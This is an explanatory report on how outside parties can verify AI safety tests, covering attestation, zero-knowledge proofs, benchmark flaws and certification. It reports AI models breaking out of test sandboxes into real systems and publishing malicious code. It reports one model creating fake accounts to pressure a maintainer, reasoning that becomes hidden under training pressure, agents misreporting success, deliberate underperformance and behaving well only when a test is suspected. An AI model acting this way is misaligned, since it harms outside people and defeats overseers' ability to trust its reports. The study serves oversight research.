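A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the memory that programs in this area use, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it. The chip can also report what it is running, through a procedure called remote attestation. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When a program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with the key. An outsider uses the manufacturer's public key to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the hash with the expected one. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the result as proof that nobody has tampered with the code running on the chips.

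An attestable audit lets a developer and a tester run a test that neither would trust the other to run alone. They first agree on the test program. The developer then supplies the model and the tester supplies the requests, both encrypted, and the program decrypts them only inside a protected area of the computer. It runs the test and releases the score with a signed attestation that covers the program, the model and the requests. The tester never sees the weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the developer never sees the requests.

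The same technology can help show whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in the protected area are the same in testing and deployment. If the live service produces an attestation with the same hash as the test, customers are getting the tested model. An attestation for the weights alone does not cover the filters around them, so the developer would have to have the chip measure those too.

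Everyone involved still has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of its keys and the physical security of the chip. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out of the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. These researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but early versions might have to compromise on security, and the supply chain would need monitoring too.

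Attestation slows a computer down far less than a cryptographic proof does, because the chip performs the same calculations as usual. Its main requirements are suitable hardware and the work of setting it up. A large model may need several chips working together. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet support this, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

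An attestation also covers only one run, so a developer could run the agreed test 20 times and publish the attestation for the best result, unless the program keeps a count that nobody can reset or the tester supplies a fresh number for each run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an AI test, the statement is that a particular model produced this answer to this request, and the hidden information is the model's weights. The security comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. The proof takes roughly four steps:

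1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The model answers the request, and a program called the prover keeps the intermediate numbers from the calculation.
3. The prover commits to those numbers too, and hashes the commitments to choose random tests of the arithmetic. The developer can't pick easy tests, because changing any of the numbers changes the tests.
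4. The prover packs the results into a proof, which anyone can check against the commitment, the request and the answer.

Random tests work because checking arithmetic can take far less effort than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that AW = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A checker would need a billion steps to confirm this by ordinary multiplication. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether A(Wr) = Cr, which takes three million steps. If C contains an error and the checker draws r from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

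In 2024, researchers first demonstrated this approach end to end for evaluations. Their system converted models from a common file format into a form suitable for proofs and proved how the models had scored on a test. It also let a customer demand proof that a later answer came from the model with the proven score. The difficulty was the computing time that proofs required. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, needed about 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion weights.

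*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reduced the work of proving a matrix multiplication. Multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix ordinarily takes a × n × b steps, but the size of the paper's proof problem grows only with a × n + n × b. The prover can also reuse its work on the weights for later requests, which suits a test that sends thousands of requests to one model.

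Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) then introduced FlashProve. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rather than one of its own Claude models. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a high-end AI chip. At that rate, a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds, compared with 15 minutes for zkLLM, though the hardware and set-ups differ.

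Pogorelec's figures give a rough cost for the 3,000-request test if every request and answer together came to 1,024 tokens:

| Task | Reported figure | For 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model | 39 minutes |
| Producing the proofs | 110 tokens a second on one chip | Just under 8 hours |
| Storing the proofs | 18.78 MB each | 56 GB |
| Checking the proofs one after another | 17 seconds each on 24 processor threads | About 14 hours |

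A developer could easily do this for an important test. Proving every answer in a public service would be much harder, because FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the same model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. A service that runs on 1,000 chips would need at least 72,000.

Spot checks would take far less computation than proving every answer. The provider would commit to each answer as it sent it, and customers or an outside firm would later demand proofs for a random few. If the provider had substituted another model for 1% of answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. The provider must not know which answers will be checked until it has committed to them.

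Anyone relying on a proof still has to trust the program that checks it. The FlashProve team wrote a slow checker in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies mathematical proofs, and a fast one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, and somebody has to compare them by hand. The prover, which generates the proofs, has not been formally verified. This matters more to the model's developer than to an outside firm. A faulty prover might leak information about the model's weights, but a sound checker rejects a false proof whatever produced it.

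Even a flawless proof links an answer only to a commitment, so the firm still has to establish that the commitment belongs to the model on sale. A proof for one answer also doesn't show how many other answers the developer generated and discarded, so the protocol has to fix the source of randomness as well as the request.

Hidden rehearsals remain the weakest point in verification. If proofs take 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use, the same 3,000 requests without proofs take about six and a half minutes on one chip. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors might account for a data centre's chip-hours to detect a large training run, but six minutes would be too little to notice. Inspectors may learn more from people, since an engineer who ran the rehearsals would know about them. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for many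 kinds of claim.

### Faults that came to light in 2026

Several faults at Anthropic show which of these checks matter in practice. None of them involved a forged record or a secretly substituted model.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In the tests, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the test environments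 and a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

The settings did not match the protocol, which someone could have discovered in seconds by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic says that carefully validating internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner. Registration would have put "no internet access" in writing, but someone would still have had to test the connection. A hash of the faulty configuration file would have matched. A FlashProve proof would also have passed, since Claude did write the commands used in the attacks. Repeating the test in the same environment would have repeated the fault, as happened when Claude attacked one company in four separate runs.

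The logs contained evidence of the three incidents, but it went unread. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the same evidence without making anyone read it. In a letter to Anthropic, members of the U.S. House of Representatives complained that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The review also missed an incident. Anthropic said in a later assessment that it had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and that the search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The runs included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. With a complete register of runs and a connection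 test recorded for each, the searchers would have known where to look.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four one time in sixteen, and its designers already knew what these four looked like.

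A model's commentary can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the run with the malicious package. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. The firm could reduce this risk by having a reviewer look at the model's actions and the network records without the commentary. It could also plant known break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer finds.

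Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and their logging.

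A test of the public product could have found the filters working and missed this failure. Proof that contractors were using the right model would not have helped either. Even an attestation for the filter software might have passed, because the setting that disabled the filter could have been part of the approved program. Two simple checks would probably have caught the failure. One is to send a planted harmful request through every route into the model, including the contractors' platforms, and see whether the filter stops it. The other is to compare the number of exchanges on each route with the number of entries in the filter's log, which would have shown millions of exchanges and no entries.

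Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and staff had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Like any count made by an AI model, this one leaves out whatever the model missed.

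Anthropic found these faults in its own records and chose to publish them, so they are a poor guide to how common such faults are elsewhere. Still, the most useful checks in all these cases were basic: trying the connection, counting the log entries and keeping a full list of runs. When a developer is honestly mistaken about its own systems, a firm would do better to start by testing those systems directly than by seeking cryptographic proof, which is most valuable against a developer that wants to deceive.

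### The most a firm could sign

Suppose that every method worked perfectly for the 3,000 requests, including some future way to rule out secret rehearsals. The firm could give exact times and name the exact model. It would still have to write that the grader marked no answers harmful, rather than that none were harmful. It could vouch for the public service only on the dates it checked. Its statement might read:

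> On 4 May, the developer sent each of the 3,000 registered requests once to the model with the registered fingerprint, using the registered settings and filters. The registered grader scored all 3,000 answers and marked none harmful. The developer has not run these requests on this model at any other time. On 1 June, the public service used the same model, settings and filters.

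## Why a faithfully run test can still miss danger

Even if the firm's statement about the 3,000 requests is entirely true, the model may be dangerous. The test might measure the wrong thing or leave out the requests that matter, and a model can behave differently once it is in use. Researchers found examples of all these problems in 2025 and 2026, some in tests that leading developers rely on.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

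A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used an AI model to help sort the 2,189 matches. Twenty-nine experts then made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each benchmark, such as how its makers defined what they wanted to measure, where the tasks came from and how they scored the answers.

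About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness." About 61% of the benchmarks measured several things at once, and a single combined score can hide a failure in one of them. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name refers to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

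One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it copes with larger numbers, which are hard for language models. Similarly, a list of harmful requests written in tidy English by a developer's own staff could make a model look safer than it is.

The percentages are approximate. When experts reviewed 46 of the papers a second time, agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement). The review covers academic papers, and only 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, which is whether a model acts as people intend. Developers' private safety tests may be better or worse.

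An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Testers usually score what an agent achieves rather than what it says, but these scores can still be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list of good practices. Seven had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring methods that could count a failure as a success or the reverse. All ten had gaps in their reporting.

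The clearest case is τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that tried to help the customers.

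| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can reach the files used to grade them | An agent could score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The checks vary too little to expose some faulty programs | About 31 percentage points too high |
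| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | One kind of attack counts even if the command never ran | 32.5% too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 web-browser tasks | 28 percentage points too low for one agent on those 46 tasks |

SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had the same problem even though people had vetted its checks by hand. Faulty repairs can still pass, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 places on its public ranking are wrong as a result.

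Only some of these errors would hide danger. If a test of hacking ability gives too high a score, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and somebody may waste time on a false alarm. The OSWorld error is more worrying in a safety test, because broken tasks make a model look less capable. The τ-bench error is more worrying too, because a refusal test also counts inaction as success. An outside firm that repeated any of these tests exactly would have got the same wrong score.

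Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who distrusts the answers can read the reasoning for signs of cheating, but this evidence can also be misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the grader without really doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

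A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have missed one shortcut in nine at first and more than one in three later, while seeing an apparent large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. But an outside firm asked to verify the 61% fall in mentions would have confirmed it, even though a reviewer reading the reasoning would have been missing a larger share of the shortcuts.

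### How much a clean run rules out

Even with a perfect grader and well-chosen requests, 3,000 clean answers still leave room for a harm rate of up to about 0.1%. This limit is the rate p at which n independent requests would have only a 5% chance of all getting clean answers:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers in a test of 3,000 requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians get this figure from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of requests tested to give an upper limit with about 95% confidence. If people send the model ten million similar requests, it could give up to 10,000 harmful answers. To lower that limit to ten, the developer would need to test three million requests without any failures.

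The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on how dangerous the model seemed before the test.

A weak grader raises the limit. If the grader catches only a share c of harmful answers, a clean score limits only the harmful answers the grader would have caught, and the rule becomes p ≈ 3/(cn). The limit doubles to 20,000 harmful answers in ten million if the grader misses half of them, and there is no limit if it misses them all.

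A low average rate of harmful answers also offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The rule gives no limit on the failure rate for kinds of requests that the test left out. Suppose all 3,000 test requests were in English, but one in 1,000 harmful requests in real use is in Tamil, and the model answers every one of those. Ten million harmful requests would then lead to 10,000 harmful answers, and a test in English would find none of them however long it ran. A random sample of 3,000 harmful requests from real use would have a 95% chance of including at least one in Tamil. But before release there may be no real requests to sample, and after release attackers look for requests that nobody has tried.

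### Tests that are too easy

A test of dangerous abilities can also be too easy to show the limit of what a model can do. A model that completes every task may be capable of more, so the tester needs to include tasks that are beyond it.

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, picked 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the abilities of one of Anthropic's most capable models. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model METR had evaluated before could do. Its weaknesses included occasional misreadings of subtle instructions and poor choices about what to prioritise in a separate research task. Even so, METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities with these tasks, and wrote that it would have to develop more hard ones to do so by testing alone.

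METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the test results, which roughly fit the trend from earlier models, and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on judgement about a trend, and the main worry is a model that departs from that trend.

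An outside firm could confirm that METR ran all 38 tasks and recorded the scores correctly, but the upper bound would be as uncertain as before. Readers know about this problem because METR told them. Another tester might publish the same scores and let readers assume that the tasks had found the model's limits.

Sometimes the relevant test does not yet exist when a model is released. Cheng points out that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before there was a benchmark for how well a model can control its own written reasoning. When the benchmark appeared, the model was unusually good at it. This ability matters to anyone who relies on written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but no check of Google's tests at the time of release could have identified the score as missing, because the benchmark did not exist.

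### Low scores with other causes

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the tester did not bring the ability out, or because the model held back. The score alone does not show which happened.

Poor elicitation can come from small technical choices. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. In WebArena, a test of how well agents use websites, limits on how often an agent could contact a site stopped some agents from finishing their tasks. These failures look like a lack of skill unless somebody reads the logs.

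Testing a model at its highest effort setting can also understate its ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at first reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, when set to "max effort". Two days later Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". A tester who reasonably chose the highest setting would have missed the model's best performance, even though the report accurately recorded the setting.

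A test can also miss danger if the tester has too little access to the model. Safeguards that block hacking can block a test of hacking ability, so Anthropic and other testers often switch them off for such tests. A tester with only the public product may be unable to do this. The score could then be accurate for the product but understate what someone could do with the model if they got around the safeguards or stole it.

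A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to deal with. It would have no reason to do so in the 3,000-request test, where it passes by refusing. But in a test of weapons knowledge, a model trained to seek approval or continued use might benefit from appearing ignorant. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so at least one leading developer thinks the possibility is worth checking.

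A tester can check for deliberate underperformance by training a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy's score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability already. If the score stays low, the training may have been too weak, so this check is better at exposing hidden ability than at ruling it out. The tester can also search the model's written reasoning for a decision to do badly, but Google's accidental penalty shows that training can make a model mention such behavior less often without reducing the behavior.

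### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour can be misleading when a model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is probably being tested. An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to interpret a model's behaviour when the model has a view on whether its surroundings are real.

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well models could break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake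 accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The project did not accept the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The open connection was a mistake in Anthropic's own incidents, but AISI had chosen it for these runs, so comparing the settings with the protocol would have found nothing wrong.

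During the attack, Mythos 5 called the real people it was targeting "personas" and said they were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether this belief explained what the model did. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the point in the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

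They then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. When the model continued its task, another program simulated the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would cause harm and was outside the test. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs. That is alarming even though, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's standing instructions, which a model might respect more than its own summary.

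In this experiment, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

This is a serious problem for a test like the 3,000 requests, which asks a model one question at a time. A model may answer a direct question well and then act against its own answer during a long task. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) points out that people increasingly leave models to do such tasks without supervision.

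Reading the models' reasoning would have caught only some of the attacks. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, as one would expect if the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing.

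The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in this experiment. Anthropic may have trained it better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think its suspicion that it was being tested may explain part of the improvement. They found that its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be facing a test of its alignment, and models that notice this generally do not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of newer models' better behavior comes from better training rather than awareness of the test.

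A model that has learned not to attack strangers and a model that refrains only when it suspects a test would leave much the same log, with no attack in it. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not be confident in the results. They included it in a second evaluation, which put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and found the same kind of attack in models other than Mythos 5.

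A model can also behave worse because it believes, sometimes wrongly, that nothing is real. Mythos 5 was attacking a real person when it reasoned that the person was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes earlier incidents at Anthropic in which the people running the test had told Claude the same thing. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models claim to be in a simulation even in ordinary use. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust in those circumstances, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well that may be absent in ordinary use.

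Suppose a model treats a share u of n test requests as real and refuses the rest because it suspects a test. If the grader catches a share c of harmful answers and finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/(cun) on the rate of harm in real use. With 3,000 requests, a grader that catches half of the harmful answers (c = 0.5) and a model that recognises 80% of the requests as tests (u = 0.2), the limit is 1%, or 100,000 harmful answers in ten million. It would be 0.1% if the grader caught every harmful answer and the model treated every request as real. Experts can estimate c by regrading a sample of answers, but no comparable method exists for u, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

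Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said that the tests had been converted. Such records show what models do for real users, but they are collected after release and cover only the tasks those users set.

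### Changes after the test

A test result may also stop applying because the system changes. The previous checks can show whether customers get the tested model on a given day, but its behaviour also depends on the safeguards around it and any further training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Suppose the firm had watched Fable 5.1 refuse all 3,000 requests. Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards and might answer some of them, so the result would be weak evidence about Mythos, even though the fingerprints of the two configurations' weights would match.

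Safeguards may also change soon after a developer describes them. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026. By 11 June, its list of corrections referred to an earlier description of "the initial version" of the safeguards on developing advanced language models. A reader of the first edition would already have needed to check whether the safeguards it described were still current.

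Customers can also change some models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on their own data. In an article about Google's safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported an expert's warning that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model. A bank that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about loans may not think to check whether it still refuses to help with fraud. The developer's test results would still be accurate for the original model, but the bank no longer uses that model.

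### What better rules could fix

A supporter of process assurance could reply that these are reasons to write better rules. A rule could require developers to validate their tests, and an outside firm could then check that they had. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already sets requirements for the quality of evaluations.

The work on CVE-Bench suggests that set procedures can catch faults in a test. Zhu and colleagues followed their checklist of procedures and reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. One step was to do several trial runs. Agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack, which made the researchers suspicious, and they found a shortcut in the test environment. After they closed it, success rates fell by 10%. A rule that required trial runs, or just a run with an agent that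 does nothing, would expose many faults of this kind with little effort.

A rule could also require comparisons between tests. Scores on a good test should correlate with scores on other tests of the same property, and much less with scores on tests of something else. Researchers call these two patterns convergent and discriminant validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to examine 56 benchmarks. If models' scores on a refusal test followed their politeness scores more closely than their scores on other refusal tests, the developer would have reason to think the test was measuring politeness.

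| Problem | What a rule could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scoring | A do-nothing run, regrading by experts, trials on a model known to be dangerous | Disagreement about what counts as harmful |
| Too few requests | A minimum number for each kind of harm, with the limit that a clean run supports | Kinds of request that nobody has thought of |
| Tasks that are too easy | A statement of whether the test found the model's limits | The work of writing harder tasks as models improve |
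| Weak elicitation | Several settings, a minimum number of hours, skilled outside testers | Whether a better method would have got more out of the model |
| Recognition of the test | Reports of how often the model mentions a test, comparison with real use | Recognition that the model does not mention |
| Changes after the test | New tests after specified changes | Changes made by customers |

A rule that required only "evidence of validity" would achieve little, because 53% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review already offered some. In some cases this was only the authors' suggestion that their design better reflected users' intentions. The reviewers still found weaknesses in almost all of the papers. A firm would need enough expertise to judge whether a validation study was any good, and it would then be assessing the evidence for safety as well as the process.

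Some rules could make the evidence worse. If a regulator capped how often a model may mention that it is being tested, a developer could meet the cap by penalising such mentions in training. Google's figures suggest that the model might then stop mentioning tests while still recognising them. Requiring developers to report these mentions, without setting a target, would be safer.

More money and effort would mostly fix faulty scoring, small samples and missing retests, and a rule can require developers to provide both. They would also help with making tasks harder, up to a point, although METR would have to keep writing new ones as fast as models improved. But nobody yet knows how to establish that a model failed because it lacked an ability, or that it would behave the same way if it were certain that nobody was testing it. A rule can require a developer to try, but the attempt may fail.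 AISI had good reason to want a realistic simulation and had full access to the models' reasoning, yet it still had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its main experiment.

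## Certifying a management system, a laboratory or a product

Buyers and regulators often see a certificate instead of a firm's statement about one test. In conformity assessment, an assessor compares an object with a set of requirements. The object can be a product, a process, an organisation, a person or a claim. One developer may hold a certificate for its internal procedures, while another developer holds one for its model. Both can truthfully advertise a certificate, so a reader has to find out what the certifier examined.

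| Document | Object | Examiner | Period | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001 for AI) | An organisation's policies and procedures | A certification body that follows ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, for AI, ISO/IEC 42006 | Usually three years, with yearly checks | "This company's system for managing AI meets the standard" |
| Laboratory accreditation (ISO/IEC 17025) | A laboratory's competence in listed methods | An accreditation body | Up to five years, with checks in between | "This laboratory is competent to do these tests" |
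| Product certificate | A product or service | A certification body that follows ISO/IEC 17065 | Varies, often with continued testing | "This product meets these requirements" |
| SOC 2 report, type 1 | The design of a company's controls | An accounting firm | One date | "On this date, the company had suitable controls" |
| SOC 2 report, type 2 | The design and operation of those controls | An accounting firm | A past period, often three to twelve months | "The controls were suitable and worked throughout this period" |

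### Certificates for procedures

A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to set and pursue its objectives. The most familiar model is ISO 9001, the quality management standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one tolerates far more help with weapons from its models than the other.

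According to ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015), the rules for certifiers of management systems, a certificate demonstrates that the system conforms to the requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. The organisation sets these objectives itself. If a developer's objective is to release no model that fails its refusal test, the certificate is evidence that the developer can follow this rule, even if the test is weak.

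Auditors pay some attention to products, since they can class a fault as major if it raises significant doubt that products will meet their specified requirements. But they examine only a sample of the organisation's work, and ISO/IEC warn that an audit can't guarantee full conformity. Suppose a developer ran 40 safety tests last year and the auditors pick five at random to trace from plan to report. They have a one in eight chance of looking at the 3,000-request test. The developer may also release several new models before the three-year certificate expires.

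The organisation pays its certifier, and ISO/IEC recognise this as a potential threat to impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds stricter rules for AI. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. An auditor with this background should be able to recognise a missing risk assessment, but may not know whether a biologist could have got more out of the model.

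Auditors may also work without seeing all of the client's material. Before the audit, the client reports any confidential material it can't make available, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material, and must postpone the audit if it can't. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that the auditors read any test transcripts.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a certificate for a management system does not show that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that controls physical machines. Its method keeps each finding from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit unchanged and adds a separate assessment of the machine's security. The paper applies this assessment retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

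### Where the mark may not appear

Certifiers know that buyers confuse a certified management system with a certified product. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), an accreditation body's summary of the rules, a company may not put its management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any other way that suggests the product conforms to a standard. It also may not put the mark on laboratory test reports. It may print a statement on the packaging that names the company, the standard and the certifier, but the statement must not imply that the product itself is certified. A certifier that finds misuse must act, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate or go to court.

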